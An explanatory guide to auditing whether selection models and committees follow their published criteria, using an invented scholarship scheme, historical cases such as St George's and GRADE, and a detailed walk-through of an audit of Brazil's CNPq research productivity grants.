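# Checking whether a selection model follows its written criteria

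## What is being checked, and the ideas needed to check it

Funding agencies, universities, employers and lenders often publish the criteria by which they select people. Many also use a trained model, a program whose decision rule is derived from past cases, to make, copy or predict those selections. Checking such a model means finding out which recorded facts about applicants its output depends on, and comparing those facts with the written criteria.

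An invented scholarship scheme illustrates the difficulties. A foundation receives 1,000 applications a year and makes 100 awards. Its published criteria are school marks, financial need and community service. The foundation records each applicant's average mark, declared household income and hours of volunteering. It also records facts that are not part of the criteria, such as the applicant's school, home district and date of application. After five years, the foundation trains a model on its 5,000 applications and 500 awards, and uses it to draw up the shortlist.

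### Rules, decisions and model

An auditor can compare the written rules, the committee's past awards, and the model. Suppose the rules count community service, but the committee never cared much about it. Its awards then departed from the rules before anyone trained a model, and a model that closely reproduces those awards will depart from the rules too. A high score for matching past awards therefore doesn't show that the model follows the rules.

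A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London studied how colleagues chose applicants for interview, wrote a program to do the same, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its output had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. It gave women, and applicants whose surname and birthplace suggested a non-European origin, a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. A British Medical Journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, said that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview this way, and stressed that the program "was not introducing new bias" but reflecting the panel's. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's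 answer to Parliament printed in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). The panel had broken the law rather than a list of published criteria, but the same reasoning applies to criteria, because copying the panel more closely would not have made the program any more lawful.

Where a departure from the rules can creep in depends on how the developers built the system. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates three forms of automation:

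- Programmers translate written rules into code. A departure is then a bug, or the programmers' own reading of a vague clause.
- Developers train a model to repeat past human decisions, as the foundation did. The model is then only as well reasoned as the judgments it copies.
- Developers train a model to predict an outcome, for example which scholars will finish their degree. How much each fact counts then depends on how well it predicts graduation, whatever the published rules contain.

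Reading a trained model's source code is not enough to tell whether the model follows its written criteria. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code shows the learning method but not the decision rule learned from the data.

Decisions can also diverge from a model's scores after the model goes into use. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment during the admissions cycle of a selective US university. Officers saw a model's score beside each of 19,545 applications, and the researchers randomly chose which of two models supplied it. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, so even a perfect audit of either model would have explained little about who got in. An auditor therefore has to decide early whether to study the model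 or the decisions. An auditor who has only the decisions can fit a model to them, called a surrogate model, and study that.

### Four possible findings

For any factor, whether or not it is in the rules, the check can end in one of four ways.

| Finding | In the scholarship scheme |
|---|---|
| Stated and used | Marks are in the rules, and the model's scores depend on them. |
| Stated but apparently unused | Community service is in the rules, but the scores barely change with hours of volunteering. |
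| Used but unstated | Home district is not in the rules, but the scores depend on it. |
| Undetermined | Income and district go together so closely that the auditor cannot tell which of them the scores depend on. |

The word "apparently" is needed because volunteering may look irrelevant for different reasons. The committee may have ignored it, half the applicants may have left the box blank, or nearly everyone who applies may have done plenty of it. The same doubt arose over patents in *Auditing automated research assessment* (Gouveia, Silva and Amancio, 2026), which treated the official criteria for Brazilian research grants as hypotheses to test.

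A finding also belongs to one object at a time. In 2013 the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began using GRADE, a model trained on the admissions committee's past decisions, to score applicants to its PhD programme. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, the paper in which they describe their system, report that it had no input for publications, fellowships or awards, because they had no reliable automated way to extract these from the files. GRADE, then, did not use an applicant's publication list. Whether the committee did is a separate question, and no amount of study of GRADE's inputs could answer it. For the committee the right entry is "undetermined". (The department did tell reviewers to look out for the missing items themselves.)

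### Classifiers, features and labels

The scholarship model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "award" and "no award". Most classifiers compute a score first and then apply a cut-off. Logistic regression, the method behind GRADE, is the easiest to follow: multiply each recorded fact by a weight, add up the results and a constant to get a sum *s*, and convert *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Say that the foundation expresses marks, need and service as distances from the average applicant, in standard deviations, and that training produces

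*s* = 1.2 × marks + 0.8 × need + 0.3 × service − 2.5.

An applicant who is average on all three gets *s* = −2.5, a probability of about 8%. One who is a standard deviation above average on marks and need, and average on service, gets *s* = −0.5, or about 38%. Other kinds of classifier, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees, have no short formula like this to read.

Features are the recorded facts that go into the sum. Each stands for a criterion or part of one, and is easy to confuse with it. Declared household income, for example, is a feature that stands for the criterion "financial need", but it leaves out debts, savings and the number of children at home. In an absurd case recounted in the same textbook chapter, an assessor for a state care programme entered "none" in the field for foot problems for a person whose feet had been amputated. One criterion can also turn into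 many features. Waters and Miikkulainen encoded each PhD application as 427 numbers, and training gave only 58 of them a nonzero weight.

A training label is the answer attached to each past case, which the training procedure tries to reproduce. In the scholarship files it is "awarded" or "not awarded". That label records what the committee decided, which may not match who met the criteria. Careful labelling does not remove the problem, because labels also depend on how the question is worded. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same object differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it violates a rule. Using a model trained on the factual answers to make judgments about rules introduces a notable error. A clerk who ticks "income below the threshold" and a committee member who ticks "in need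 of support" may well label the same applicants differently, and so produce different models.

### AUC, cross-validation and p-values

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, is a poor guide when few applicants succeed, because a model that rejected everyone would still be right most of the time. Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge this problem with GRADE. It predicted 87.1% of the committee's 2013 decisions correctly, but rejecting everyone would have scored 84.4%, since the committee admitted only 92 of 588 applicants.

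AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen selected applicant above a randomly chosen unselected one, with ties counting half. Suppose two selected applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unselected applicants have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a selected applicant with an unselected one, and the selected applicant scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The program that rejects everyone gives all applicants the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

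Either figure means little if it is calculated on the cases the model trained on, because a flexible model can memorise them. Cross-validation avoids this problem. The foundation divides its 5,000 applications into five parts, or folds, of about 1,000. It trains the model on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been used once as the test, and averages the five results. If someone applied in two different years, both applications should go in the same fold. Otherwise the model will be tested on someone whose other application it trained on.

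A p-value helps distinguish a real pattern from luck. Suppose past winners had on average six more hours of volunteering than the other applicants. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the auditor shuffles the hours at random among all 5,000 applicants, recomputes the gap, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 20 of the shuffles give a gap of six hours or more, the p-value is about 0.02. This means that if volunteering were unrelated to the awards, a gap this large would occur about one time in fifty.

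This small p-value is not the probability that volunteering is irrelevant. It also does not show that the *model* depends on volunteering hours, because winners may volunteer more only because they go to schools that organise it. A large p-value would not show that the committee ignored volunteering, since a weak effect in a small dataset can also produce a large p-value.

### Why accuracy is not enough

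A model can predict the awards very well without having found the criteria behind them. Suppose one scholarship model scores applicants on marks and household income, and another scores them on marks and home district. Poor families in this region mostly live in a few districts, so the two models make the same decision on 990 of 1,000 applicants, and their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. But the second model uses home district in place of the need criterion. A poor applicant from a rich district loses the award under this model, and it may make many more errors if the foundation's applicants start to come from another region.

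Copying human judgment has the same weakness. The textbook chapter describes an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Because good essays tend to contain such words, the model could match human graders reasonably well without checking whether the argument holds together.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. This is called the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced to the field in 2001. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues measured it in neural networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). They trained pools of 100 networks with the same design and data, varying only sources of randomness such as the starting weights. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For pairs of networks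 that gave the same answer on the same case, they listed the *k* features that contributed most to each network's answer and computed the share of the *k* that appeared on both lists. For the two scholarship models with *k* = 2, that share would be one half, since only marks appear on both lists.

Networks that gave the same answer did not always produce the same feature lists. On the three tabular datasets, the lists generally overlapped least between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The warning about accuracy holds despite two limitations. The data were spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grant or scholarship files. Apicella and colleagues also caution that different feature lists do not conclusively prove that networks work differently inside, because the methods that produce the lists have their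 own quirks.

Two models with similar accuracy can even score the same applicants differently. The two models in the admissions experiment had the same features and training procedure, and only their historical data differed slightly. Lee and colleagues found that the models performed similarly overall but disagreed on which tenth of the ranking over 70% of applicants belonged in. An auditor therefore has to measure directly what a model relies on.

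### Good criteria and equal treatment

A model can follow its written criteria perfectly even when the criteria are foolish. In the textbook chapter's example, a coach consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. If the coach had published that rule, the kind of audit described here would find nothing wrong. Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean that a decision-maker announces rules and applies them consistently in every case, and they say that this does not make the rules good policy. The audit leaves the foundation and its critics to debate whether volunteering should count towards a scholarship.

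Unequal treatment of groups needs its own test. The foundation's model might apply all three criteria exactly and still give fewer awards to teenagers who look after younger siblings and have no time to volunteer. The two questions are easy to confuse, as the work on GRADE shows. When Waters and Miikkulainen included gender, ethnicity and national origin as features, training gave all three a weight of zero. This means that these features added nothing useful to the prediction beyond the other features, which included the applicant's previous institutions and the wording of recommendation letters. Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department's decisions rested on academic merit, but the zero weights don't establish that. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed in December 2020, after the department had dropped the system, objected that women's colleges and historically Black universities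 might score lower, and that letters describe women and men in different terms. One researcher was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups. Anyone who has the scores and knows the applicants' groups can easily make that comparison without knowing which features the model uses.

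## A complete example: the audit of Brazil's research productivity grants

In *Auditing automated research assessment* (April 2026), Gouveia, Silva and Amancio examined how well the official criteria for Brazil's research productivity grants match the grants that researchers hold. A committee of researchers awards these grants, not a computer program as the paper's title might suggest. Gouveia and colleagues fitted surrogate models to the committee's past decisions in computer science, so their findings are about those decisions.

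### The grant and its levels

The National Council for Scientific and Technological Development, known by its Portuguese initials, CNPq, is a Brazilian federal agency that funds research. Its research productivity grant (*Produtividade em Pesquisa*, or PQ) pays individual researchers a supplementary stipend, and academics regard it as a mark of distinction. CNPq's technical note *Nota Técnica Painel de Bolsas de Produtividade em Pesquisa (PQ)* describes it as a grant for researchers who stand out among their peers. Until 2023 the grant had five levels, which were, from lowest to highest, 2, 1D, 1C, 1B and 1A. In 2024 CNPq replaced these with three levels, C, B and A. The audit uses the old levels because it covers computer science grants from 2002 to 2023.

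Albertini and Backes (2024), in *Productivity profile of CNPq scholarship researchers in computer science*, counted 185 computer scientists whose grants began in March 2022. About 70% were at level 2, and only seven, just under 4%, were at 1A, the top level.

Under the rules for the 2024 to 2026 calls, CNPq's *Critérios para avaliação de Bolsas de Produtividade, PQ e DT*, the computer science committee first checks each applicant's CV against the minimum requirements for a level, then ranks those who meet them. It also considers the research proposal and the opinions of outside reviewers. How many people can move up depends partly on the money available at each level. Applicants do not pick their own level, at least under the new system. CNPq told applicants in the 2024 call that every application entered at level C and that the committee could then place it at any of the three levels.

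The minimum time since completing a doctorate is important for the audit's results. In 2022, according to Albertini and Backes, researchers had to have completed a doctorate by 2019 to be eligible for level 2, the lower level, and by 2014 for level 1. The minimums were therefore three and eight years. The geosciences committee set the same minimums in CNPq's *Critérios definidos pelos Comitês de Assessoramento para avaliação e classificação das propostas* (2023), which applied from 2021 to 2023. The newer computer science rules still require eight years for levels A and B, and require two years for level C.

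### Five families of criteria

Gouveia and colleagues took their criteria from the 2024–2026 rules, which sort them into five families. For each criterion, they looked for a countable feature in the data. By their breakdown, the five families contain 33 criteria, ten of which have no such feature.

| Family | Criteria with at least one feature | Criteria with none |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic production | Number, regularity and venue of publications; citations; h-index; first authorship; limits on conference papers and on work outside computer science; repeated co-authorship | Rigour of peer review |
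| Training of researchers | Supervision from undergraduate to postdoctoral level; courses and teaching materials; examination boards | Founding research groups; students' part in the results; prizes for supervised theses |
| National and international recognition | Organising events; editorial boards; peer review; advisory committees; awards; management posts | Contributions to public policy |
| Technological, social and governmental contributions | Technologies developed; patents; registered software | Company creation; adoption by industry; effect on public policy; demonstrated social impact |
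| Research projects and networks | Funded projects; number and spread of co-authors | Role in each project |

(The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.)

The features leave out the research proposal and the reviewers' opinions, although the committee considers both. CNPq also wrote these rules for calls that came after every grant in the data, so the comparison assumes that earlier committees used much the same criteria.

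The features come from Lattes, the national platform where Brazilian researchers keep their CVs, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works that supplies publication and citation figures. Gouveia and colleagues split many of the counts into three periods: the last five years, the five years before that, and everything earlier. A model could therefore distinguish a researcher with 30 recent papers from one with 30 old papers.

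The same researcher can appear in the data several times, at different dates, so Gouveia and colleagues kept all of a person's records in the same fold.

The audit does not report how many researchers or grants its results are based on. This matters most for level 1A. If the 2022 round were the whole dataset, each of five folds would contain one or two 1A researchers, and an AUC calculated on them would be close to worthless. The dataset covers two decades of grants, so it must include more 1A researchers than that, but a reader cannot tell how many.

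### Two tasks and six models

The audit gives the models two tasks. The first is to separate researchers at any of the four upper levels from those at level 2, and the second is to separate 1A researchers from all other grant holders. Neither task includes unsuccessful applicants, so the audit covers the criteria for rank among grant holders, not the criteria for getting a grant.

Four of the six models combine hundreds of decision trees. Random Forest and Extra Trees grow randomised trees separately and combine their predictions, while XGBoost and LightGBM add trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors. Gouveia and colleagues chose tree-based models because they handle overlapping features and irregular relationships well. They argue that if such models can find no signal in a feature, the signal is probably absent. For comparison, they added two linear models, logistic regression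 and a linear support vector machine. Both add up weighted features, but they use different methods to choose the weights.

With all the features available, the models reached these average AUCs over five folds:

| Model | Level 1 against level 2 | 1A against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.906 | 0.966 |
| LightGBM | 0.902 | 0.961 |
| Random Forest | 0.891 | 0.941 |
| Extra Trees | 0.890 | 0.945 |
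| Linear support vector machine | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Logistic regression | 0.808 | 0.890 |

The best figure, 0.966, means that XGBoost scored a randomly chosen 1A researcher above a randomly chosen researcher from a lower level about 97 times in 100. The standard deviation across folds was between 0.02 and 0.03 for nearly every model, so the differences among the four tree-based models are too small to mean much. The linear models performed clearly worse.

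Every model did better on the 1A task. Gouveia and colleagues conclude that the levels carry a strong statistical signal, and they suggest that the selection of awardees "could be largely automated", especially at 1A. The tasks don't support that suggestion, because they included only existing grant holders and so didn't test whether a model could decide which applicants to reject.

### Grouping the features into blocks

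Many of the features overlap. Someone with many publications usually has many citations and co-authors too, so a model without one of these counts can partly recover it from the others. Gouveia and colleagues therefore grouped related features into feature blocks and tested each block as a unit. They first grouped the counts for different periods of the same attribute, such as journal papers. They then merged attributes so that every pair in a block had a correlation of at least 0.6, measured as the highest correlation between any of their periods. This turned 45 attributes into 28 blocks, 22 of which contain a single attribute.

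The largest block, "bibliographic metrics", has eleven attributes. They include total publications, journal publications, citations and the h-index. The block also contains the measures of collaboration, such as the yearly number of foreign co-authors, which the rules place in a different family.

The block for graduate training contains master's supervisions, places on master's and doctoral examination boards, and the number of years since the researcher's first doctorate. Career length is included because it rises with the other three. Doctoral supervisions form a separate block because they did not correlate strongly enough with these measures. If the graduate training block turns out to matter, the reason could be student training, seniority, or both.

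Technology features hardly correlated with anything except one another. Gouveia and colleagues say this could be due to the nature of technology work, or to researchers leaving it off their CVs.

### Which blocks passed the test

Gouveia and colleagues counted a block as relevant if shuffling it reduced a model's performance more often than shuffling the most important of a set of pure-noise copies. They ran this check separately for each of the four tree-based models and each of the two tasks. The table gives the number of models, out of four, with which each block passed.

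| Feature block | Level 1 against level 2 | 1A against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic metrics | 4 | 4 |
| Graduate training, with years since doctorate | 4 | 4 |
| Management posts | 4 | 4 |
| Doctoral supervisions | 4 | 2 |
| Funded projects | 4 | 0 |
| Share of work outside computer science | 4 | 0 |
| First authorship and repeated co-authorship | 4 | 0 |
| Habilitation examination boards | 4 | 0 |
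| Editorial boards | 4 | 0 |
| Organising events | 4 | 0 |
| Peer review for journals | 3 | 4 |
| Undergraduate research supervisions | 2 | 4 |
| Lines of research | 2 | 2 |
| Postdoctoral supervisions | 2 | 0 |
| Advisory committees | 1 | 4 |
| Conference papers | 1 | 0 |
| Awards and honours | 0 | 2 |
| Eleven other blocks | 0 | 0 |

Ten blocks passed with all four models in the first task, and six did in the second. Only three blocks did so in both tasks: bibliographic metrics, graduate training and management posts. Gouveia and colleagues point out that these three come from three of the five families, or arguably four, since the bibliographic block also contains the collaboration measures.

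Eleven blocks failed with every model in both tasks. Six of them cover all the technology the audit recorded: patents, registered software and other technologies, each counted separately for Brazil and abroad. In the terms used for the scholarship scheme, these criteria are stated but apparently unused. The other five blocks are special courses, teaching materials, service on commissions, peer review for funding agencies, and publications in high-impact venues.

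The last of these failures is the most surprising, because the computer science committee calls publication in high-impact international venues the most important requirement for a grant at any level. Gouveia and colleagues defined a high-impact venue by the average number of citations its papers received over two years, and found that the number of papers a researcher had in such venues added nothing detectable to the other features. This surprised them too, and they suggest that general output and citations are what count in practice, or that the committee judges venues by some other standard.

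The two tasks produced rather different lists. Gouveia and colleagues interpret the first list as a check on inflated publication records. It includes the share of work outside computer science and the pattern of authorship, which could both expose someone who publishes a lot but contributes little to the field. A researcher's ability to win funding also seems to matter in the first task. None of these blocks passed with any model in the task of identifying 1A researchers, even though most of the criteria apply in theory to every level. Advisory committees passed instead, as did awards with two of the models.

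The list for 1A may be shorter because the committee applies different standards at different levels. It may also be shorter partly because there are far fewer researchers at 1A than at level 1 as a whole, and a test with fewer cases is more likely to miss a weak effect.

### Seniority on its own

Gouveia and colleagues next selected the blocks that had passed with all four models. They trained models on one block at a time and compared them with a model trained on all the selected blocks. They also tried years since the doctorate by itself. Most of the blocks were weak predictors alone, but bibliographic metrics, graduate training, and years since the doctorate each came close to the full model.

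So a model given only the date of a researcher's doctorate can sort the levels nearly as well as one given the whole selected list. Part of the explanation must be the eligibility rule. Nobody can hold a level 1 grant within eight years of a doctorate, so career length alone settles the most junior cases. But the rule can't separate two researchers who have both passed the eight-year mark. The audit's breakdown of the five families doesn't list the rule as a criterion either, and it matches years since the doctorate to none of the 33 criteria.

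A plot of career length against the h-index shows the same pattern. Level 2 grants cluster among researchers earlier in their careers, and 1A grants among those later in their careers. Level 2 grants disappear beyond a certain career length, and 1A grants are rare before a certain point. But Gouveia and colleagues saw no clear order of grant levels by h-index, and they found that the h-index varied widely among researchers of similar seniority. They therefore asked how much weight the committee gives to scientific impact and how much it implicitly gives to seniority.

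Some of the bibliographic block's predictive power may come from seniority, which would help reconcile its strong performance with this finding. Besides the h-index, the block contains counts of publications from more than ten years ago, and only people with long careers can have many of those.

Albertini and Backes had found something similar in the 2022 round by counting papers published from 2017 to 2021 in the four highest classes of Qualis, Brazil's official ranking of journals and conferences. They found that 45% of level 2 researchers had published more of these papers than the average 1A researcher. Higher levels were associated with older doctorates, but not with a larger number of recent papers. This is suggestive, but the 1A average is based on seven people. A five-year count also disadvantages senior researchers, because CNPq now has the computer science committee judge the upper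 levels on ten years of work and the entry level on five.

Gouveia and colleagues also looked for distinct types of successful researcher, such as people who rise through management and others who rise through publications. They projected the selected features onto two-dimensional maps and found no separate clusters within the levels, so researchers at the same level look fairly uniform on these features.

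### What Gouveia and colleagues conclude

Their main conclusion is that the system is consistent and highly predictable, but that "the effective criteria seem narrower than formally stated". They describe this as a potential misalignment between the regulations and the signals that drive the outcomes. Their evidence is that the models lost no significant accuracy when retrained on the selected blocks alone. They argue that people would learn more about how the committee assigns the levels from a shorter list of criteria.

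The auditors attach several reservations to their findings. They say that either the committee undervalues technological work or the CVs fail to capture it. Researchers may under-report patents and software, and company creation and social impact appear only in the free-text parts of a CV, which the audit did not analyse. The balance between conference and journal papers may have failed the test because every grant holder already meets the limit. Awards may look relevant at 1A only because top researchers are the ones who list prestigious awards.

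Gouveia and colleagues also leave open why so few blocks account for nearly all the predictive power. This could be a shortcoming of the evaluation or a result of how productivity is distributed, since they found that researchers who do well on one measure generally do well on the others.

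## Turning written rules into predictions that data can contradict

Gouveia and colleagues tested whether each criterion helps to predict a researcher's grant level. Most written rules imply more exact predictions. If a committee requires two years since the doctorate, nobody with one year should hold a grant, and having twenty years rather than ten should make no difference under that rule. An auditor who writes this pattern down before looking at the decisions can discover that the committee broke the rule. Testing only whether years since the doctorate are "important" can't reveal this, because almost any result would be compatible with the rule.

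The work has five steps:

1. Find the text in force on the date of each decision.
2. Split it into clauses that each make one demand.
3. Classify each clause, for example as a minimum or a cap.
4. Write down the pattern that the clause should leave in the scores or decisions, and what would contradict it.
5. Record which clauses have no usable data.

### Finding the text and splitting it

CNPq's committees issue their criteria for fixed periods. For instance, CNPq's *Critérios de Julgamento* (2020) for the arts covers 2018 to 2020. An auditor therefore has to check a 2019 grant and a 2025 grant against different texts. Gouveia and colleagues instead compared two decades of grants with the newest rules.

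Some documents that look like rules were never in force. *Proposta de Diretrizes de Julgamento da Chamada de Bolsas PQ-CNPq* (2020), hosted by the Brazilian Society of Applied and Computational Mathematics (SBMAC), contains guidelines for judging mathematics grants under four headings: project, scientific output, training of researchers, and national and international standing. As its title indicates, the document is a proposal. Before using it, an auditor would have to find out whether the committee adopted it.

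One sentence in the rules often contains several clauses that can be tested separately. Under CNPq's current rules, the mathematics committee counts up to ten of an applicant's articles, choosing those in the journals with the highest citation index. At most four of them may date from the sixth to the tenth year before the call. This gives three predictions. An eleventh article adds nothing unless it displaces a weaker one. A fifth article from the older period adds nothing either. An article's own citations don't affect this part of the mark, which depends on the journal. The obvious feature, a count of publications, fits none of these predictions, since a researcher with 40 articles can get the same mark as one with ten.

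Dates need the same care. Applicants must have held their doctorate for at least two years by the start of the grant, so some may not yet meet this minimum when they apply. The list should also keep any oddities in the criteria as written. For example, the social work committee requires two years since the doctorate for level A, the highest, but three for level B. This may be a drafting mistake, but the agency should decide that, because an auditor who quietly corrects the text is no longer testing the published rule.

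### The pattern each kind of rule should leave

The examples in this table all come from CNPq's rules for 2024 to 2026.

| Type of rule | Example | Expected pattern | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | Nuclear energy: ten years since the doctorate for levels A and B | Nobody below the line, and no further effect above it | A grant below the line that no exception covers |
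| Weighted score | Mathematics: output has six times the weight of the project | Each extra mark changes the total by a fixed amount | A different amount, or none |
| Cap | Psychology: a training total above 100 counts as 100 | The score rises up to the cap, then stays flat | A score that keeps rising |
| Tie-breaker | Biotechnology: patents granted or plant varieties licensed to industry, then the h-index, then five more items | An effect only between tied applicants, in the stated order | An effect between applicants whose scores clearly differ |
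| Exception | Nursing: two-thirds of the committee may waive some minimums for an outstanding scientific leader | A few cases below the line, all with that support | Cases below the line without it |
| Quota | Mathematics: at least 5% of expected funds for level C grants to people with recent doctorates | A lower cut-off for this group, if the quota changes anything | A share under 5% although enough eligible people applied |
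| Discretionary judgement | Mathematics: the committee may change a mark by up to 30% | Scatter around the formula, within that band | A change of more than 30%, or one without written reasons |

A minimum requirement is the easiest rule to contradict, because one confirmed case of a selected applicant who falls below it is enough. It is also easy to mistake for an ignored rule if the data cover only successful applicants, since all of them have met it.

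Checking for a cap requires a nonlinear model. The mathematics committee accepts up to three articles from journals outside its field, but caps the value of each at one-sixth of the top value, which it takes from the *Annals of Mathematics*. If the top value is 6, an article in an outside journal with an index of 3 counts as 1, the same as one in an outside journal with an index of 1, while an article in a mathematics journal with an index of 3 counts as 3. SBMAC (2024) objected to this cap, saying that it ignores real differences in impact and puts applied mathematics in second place. An auditor who fits a single straight line through all the journals will miss the cap and underestimate how much the mathematics journals count.

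Tie-breakers affect few decisions, so they should have low importance if the rule is followed. CNPq tells all its committees to consider diversity of gender, ethnicity, region and institution when proposals are evenly matched, but it doesn't define "evenly matched". The auditor therefore has to choose what margin counts as a tie, say a tenth of a mark, before looking at who won. The biotechnology list is headed "tie-breaking criteria", but its introductory sentence refers to "ranking and tie-breaking". If the committee also uses the list for ranking, patents could matter well beyond ties, so the auditor should write down a prediction for each reading.

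Exceptions often change how a feature should be measured. The mathematics committee extends the assessment period by two years for a researcher who has given birth or adopted a child in the last five years, and by four years for two or more births or adoptions. An auditor who counts everyone's articles over the same ten years will undercount these researchers' output and may conclude that the committee favoured them.

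A quota applies to the group, so an auditor can't detect it from a single decision. If people with recent doctorates would have received 8% of the funds anyway, the 5% quota has no effect on the results. If they would have received only 3%, some of them should win grants with lower marks than older applicants who missed out. Bonuses for particular groups change individual marks, so an auditor can check each mark separately. The education committee adds 5% to the final mark of applicants from institutions in the North, 3% in the Northeast and 2% in the Centre-West.

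Discretionary judgement is the hardest type to test, but a limit on it still gives a prediction. After calculating a preliminary mark, the mathematics committee can raise or lower it by up to 30%, so a 6 can end anywhere between 4.2 and 7.8. An applicant with preliminary mark *a* can overtake one with mark *b* only if 1.3*a* is more than 0.7*b*, so *a* must be more than about 54% of *b*. A 4.5 can finish above an 8 (5.85 against 5.6), but a 4 cannot (5.2 against 5.6). An auditor could check every case using the preliminary marks and the reasons that the committee has to record for each change, but could catch only gross reversals from the final rankings alone.

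### Recording what has no data

Auditors have to separate "no data" from "no effect", or they will report an untested criterion as ignored. Gouveia and colleagues had no feature for ten criteria. They also left out the summary CV, which evaluators read first, because they assumed its main purpose was to reduce the workload. That assumption is doubtful, at least for the rules they used. CNPq introduces the summary, in which applicants present up to five of their most important achievements, as a way to give more weight to qualitative judgement. In mathematics, a strong summary can raise a mark by up to 10%.

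Sometimes the data needed to test a rule are created only during the selection. The mathematics committee can raise a mark by up to 15% for articles in exceptionally important general journals, but it draws up the list of those journals after seeing what the applicants have published. SBMAC complained that the list was not public. The rules require the committee to record the list in the minutes of the meeting, so an auditor who obtains the minutes can test the clause afterwards, though nobody could have predicted the bonuses beforehand.

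### Stated weights and actual influence

A criterion can have very little effect even when a committee follows it exactly. Serving as scientific editor of an international journal can change a mathematics applicant's mark by at most 1%, or 0.06 on a mark of 6, so a model that ignored editorships would reproduce this part of the rules almost perfectly.

The same thing can happen, less obviously, with weighted scores. The mathematics committee calculates its preliminary mark as

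(project + 6 × output + 3 × training) / 10,

where each component is a mark out of ten. Committee members mark the project with the help of outside reviews. The output mark comes from the journals in which the applicant has published, on a scale that gives the best applicant in the call a ten. The training mark comes mainly from the students whom the applicant has supervised.

A component can separate applicants only if their marks on it differ, so weights of 60% for output, 30% for training and 10% for the project don't necessarily match each component's share of the differences between applicants. If every project received an 8, the project mark would add 0.8 to every total and would not affect the ranking. The same would be true whatever weight the project had.

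As an invented example, suppose the marks have standard deviations (a measure of their spread) of 0.5 for the project, 2.5 for output and 2 for training, and that the three are independent. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the formula for this case, which multiplies each component's weight by its standard deviation, squares the result, and divides it by the sum of these squares for all the components.

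| Component | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Squared | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Output | 6 | 2.5 | 15 | 225 | 86% |
| Training | 3 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 14% |

(Dividing the whole score by ten does not change the shares.)

The project mark explains about 0.1% of the variation in scores, even though the committee has followed its rule exactly. An auditor who expected 10% would wrongly report a policy gap.

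Squaring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A project mark one standard deviation above average adds 0.05 to the final score, while an equally high output mark adds 1.5. The ratio between these effects is 30 to 1, but the ratio between the shares of variation is 900 to 1. Even if all three components had the same spread, squaring would make their shares differ from their weights, at about 2%, 78% and 20%.

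The spread of 2 for training is generous, because the committee's own formula compresses this mark. The training mark is

*K* × (1 − *S*/40) + *S*/4,

where *S* is the number of points for supervision, capped at 40. *K* is 8 for people up to four years past the doctorate, then falls by half a mark a year until it reaches 5 at ten years. The rules describe this as a mark from 0 to 10, but the formula can't produce anything below 5. If the marks were spread evenly between 5 and 10, their standard deviation would be about 1.44, and training would explain only about 8% of the variation in the example.

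Under the formula, a longer career should also lower the training mark for the same supervision record, which few people would guess from the phrase "training of researchers". For example, two doctoral students and two undergraduate researchers are worth 20 points, which gives someone four years past the doctorate a 9 for training and someone ten years past it a 7.5. A model of this committee's preliminary marks would contradict the written rule if it rewarded seniority after accounting for supervision and output.

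Real criteria are seldom independent, and correlation changes the shares again. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have seven times the variance of the other two and all three are independent, publications explain 78% of the variation. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but by its own formula the figure should be 11%.) If all three instead have the same variance, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, teaching and administration explain about 66% each and publications only 23%. These shares add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.

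In published rankings too, a component's influence on the overall score can differ from its stated weight. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a survey of recruiters had a weight of 10%, and the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20%. Paruolo and colleagues found that the survey explained about 54% of the variation in the overall score, and the ratio about 20%.

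Putting the marks on a common scale does not solve the problem. The biotechnology committee weights publications, technology, training and the project at 25% each. It pulls in extreme scores on each component, then rescales the results to run from 0 to 10. This gives the components the same range, but most applicants may still bunch together on one component and spread out on another.

Rule-makers could choose weights that produce the influence they intend. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula that corrects the weights for the correlations between criteria. In their simulated data, two criteria with double weight should have shared four times as much variation with the total as the other three. With ordinary weighting this held only when all the correlations were nearly equal, but with the corrected weights it held throughout. Paruolo and colleagues had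 derived a similar correction and pointed out that some of the corrected weights can be negative. A negative weight on project quality, for example, would mean that a better project lowers an applicant's score, which a funding agency could not easily defend.

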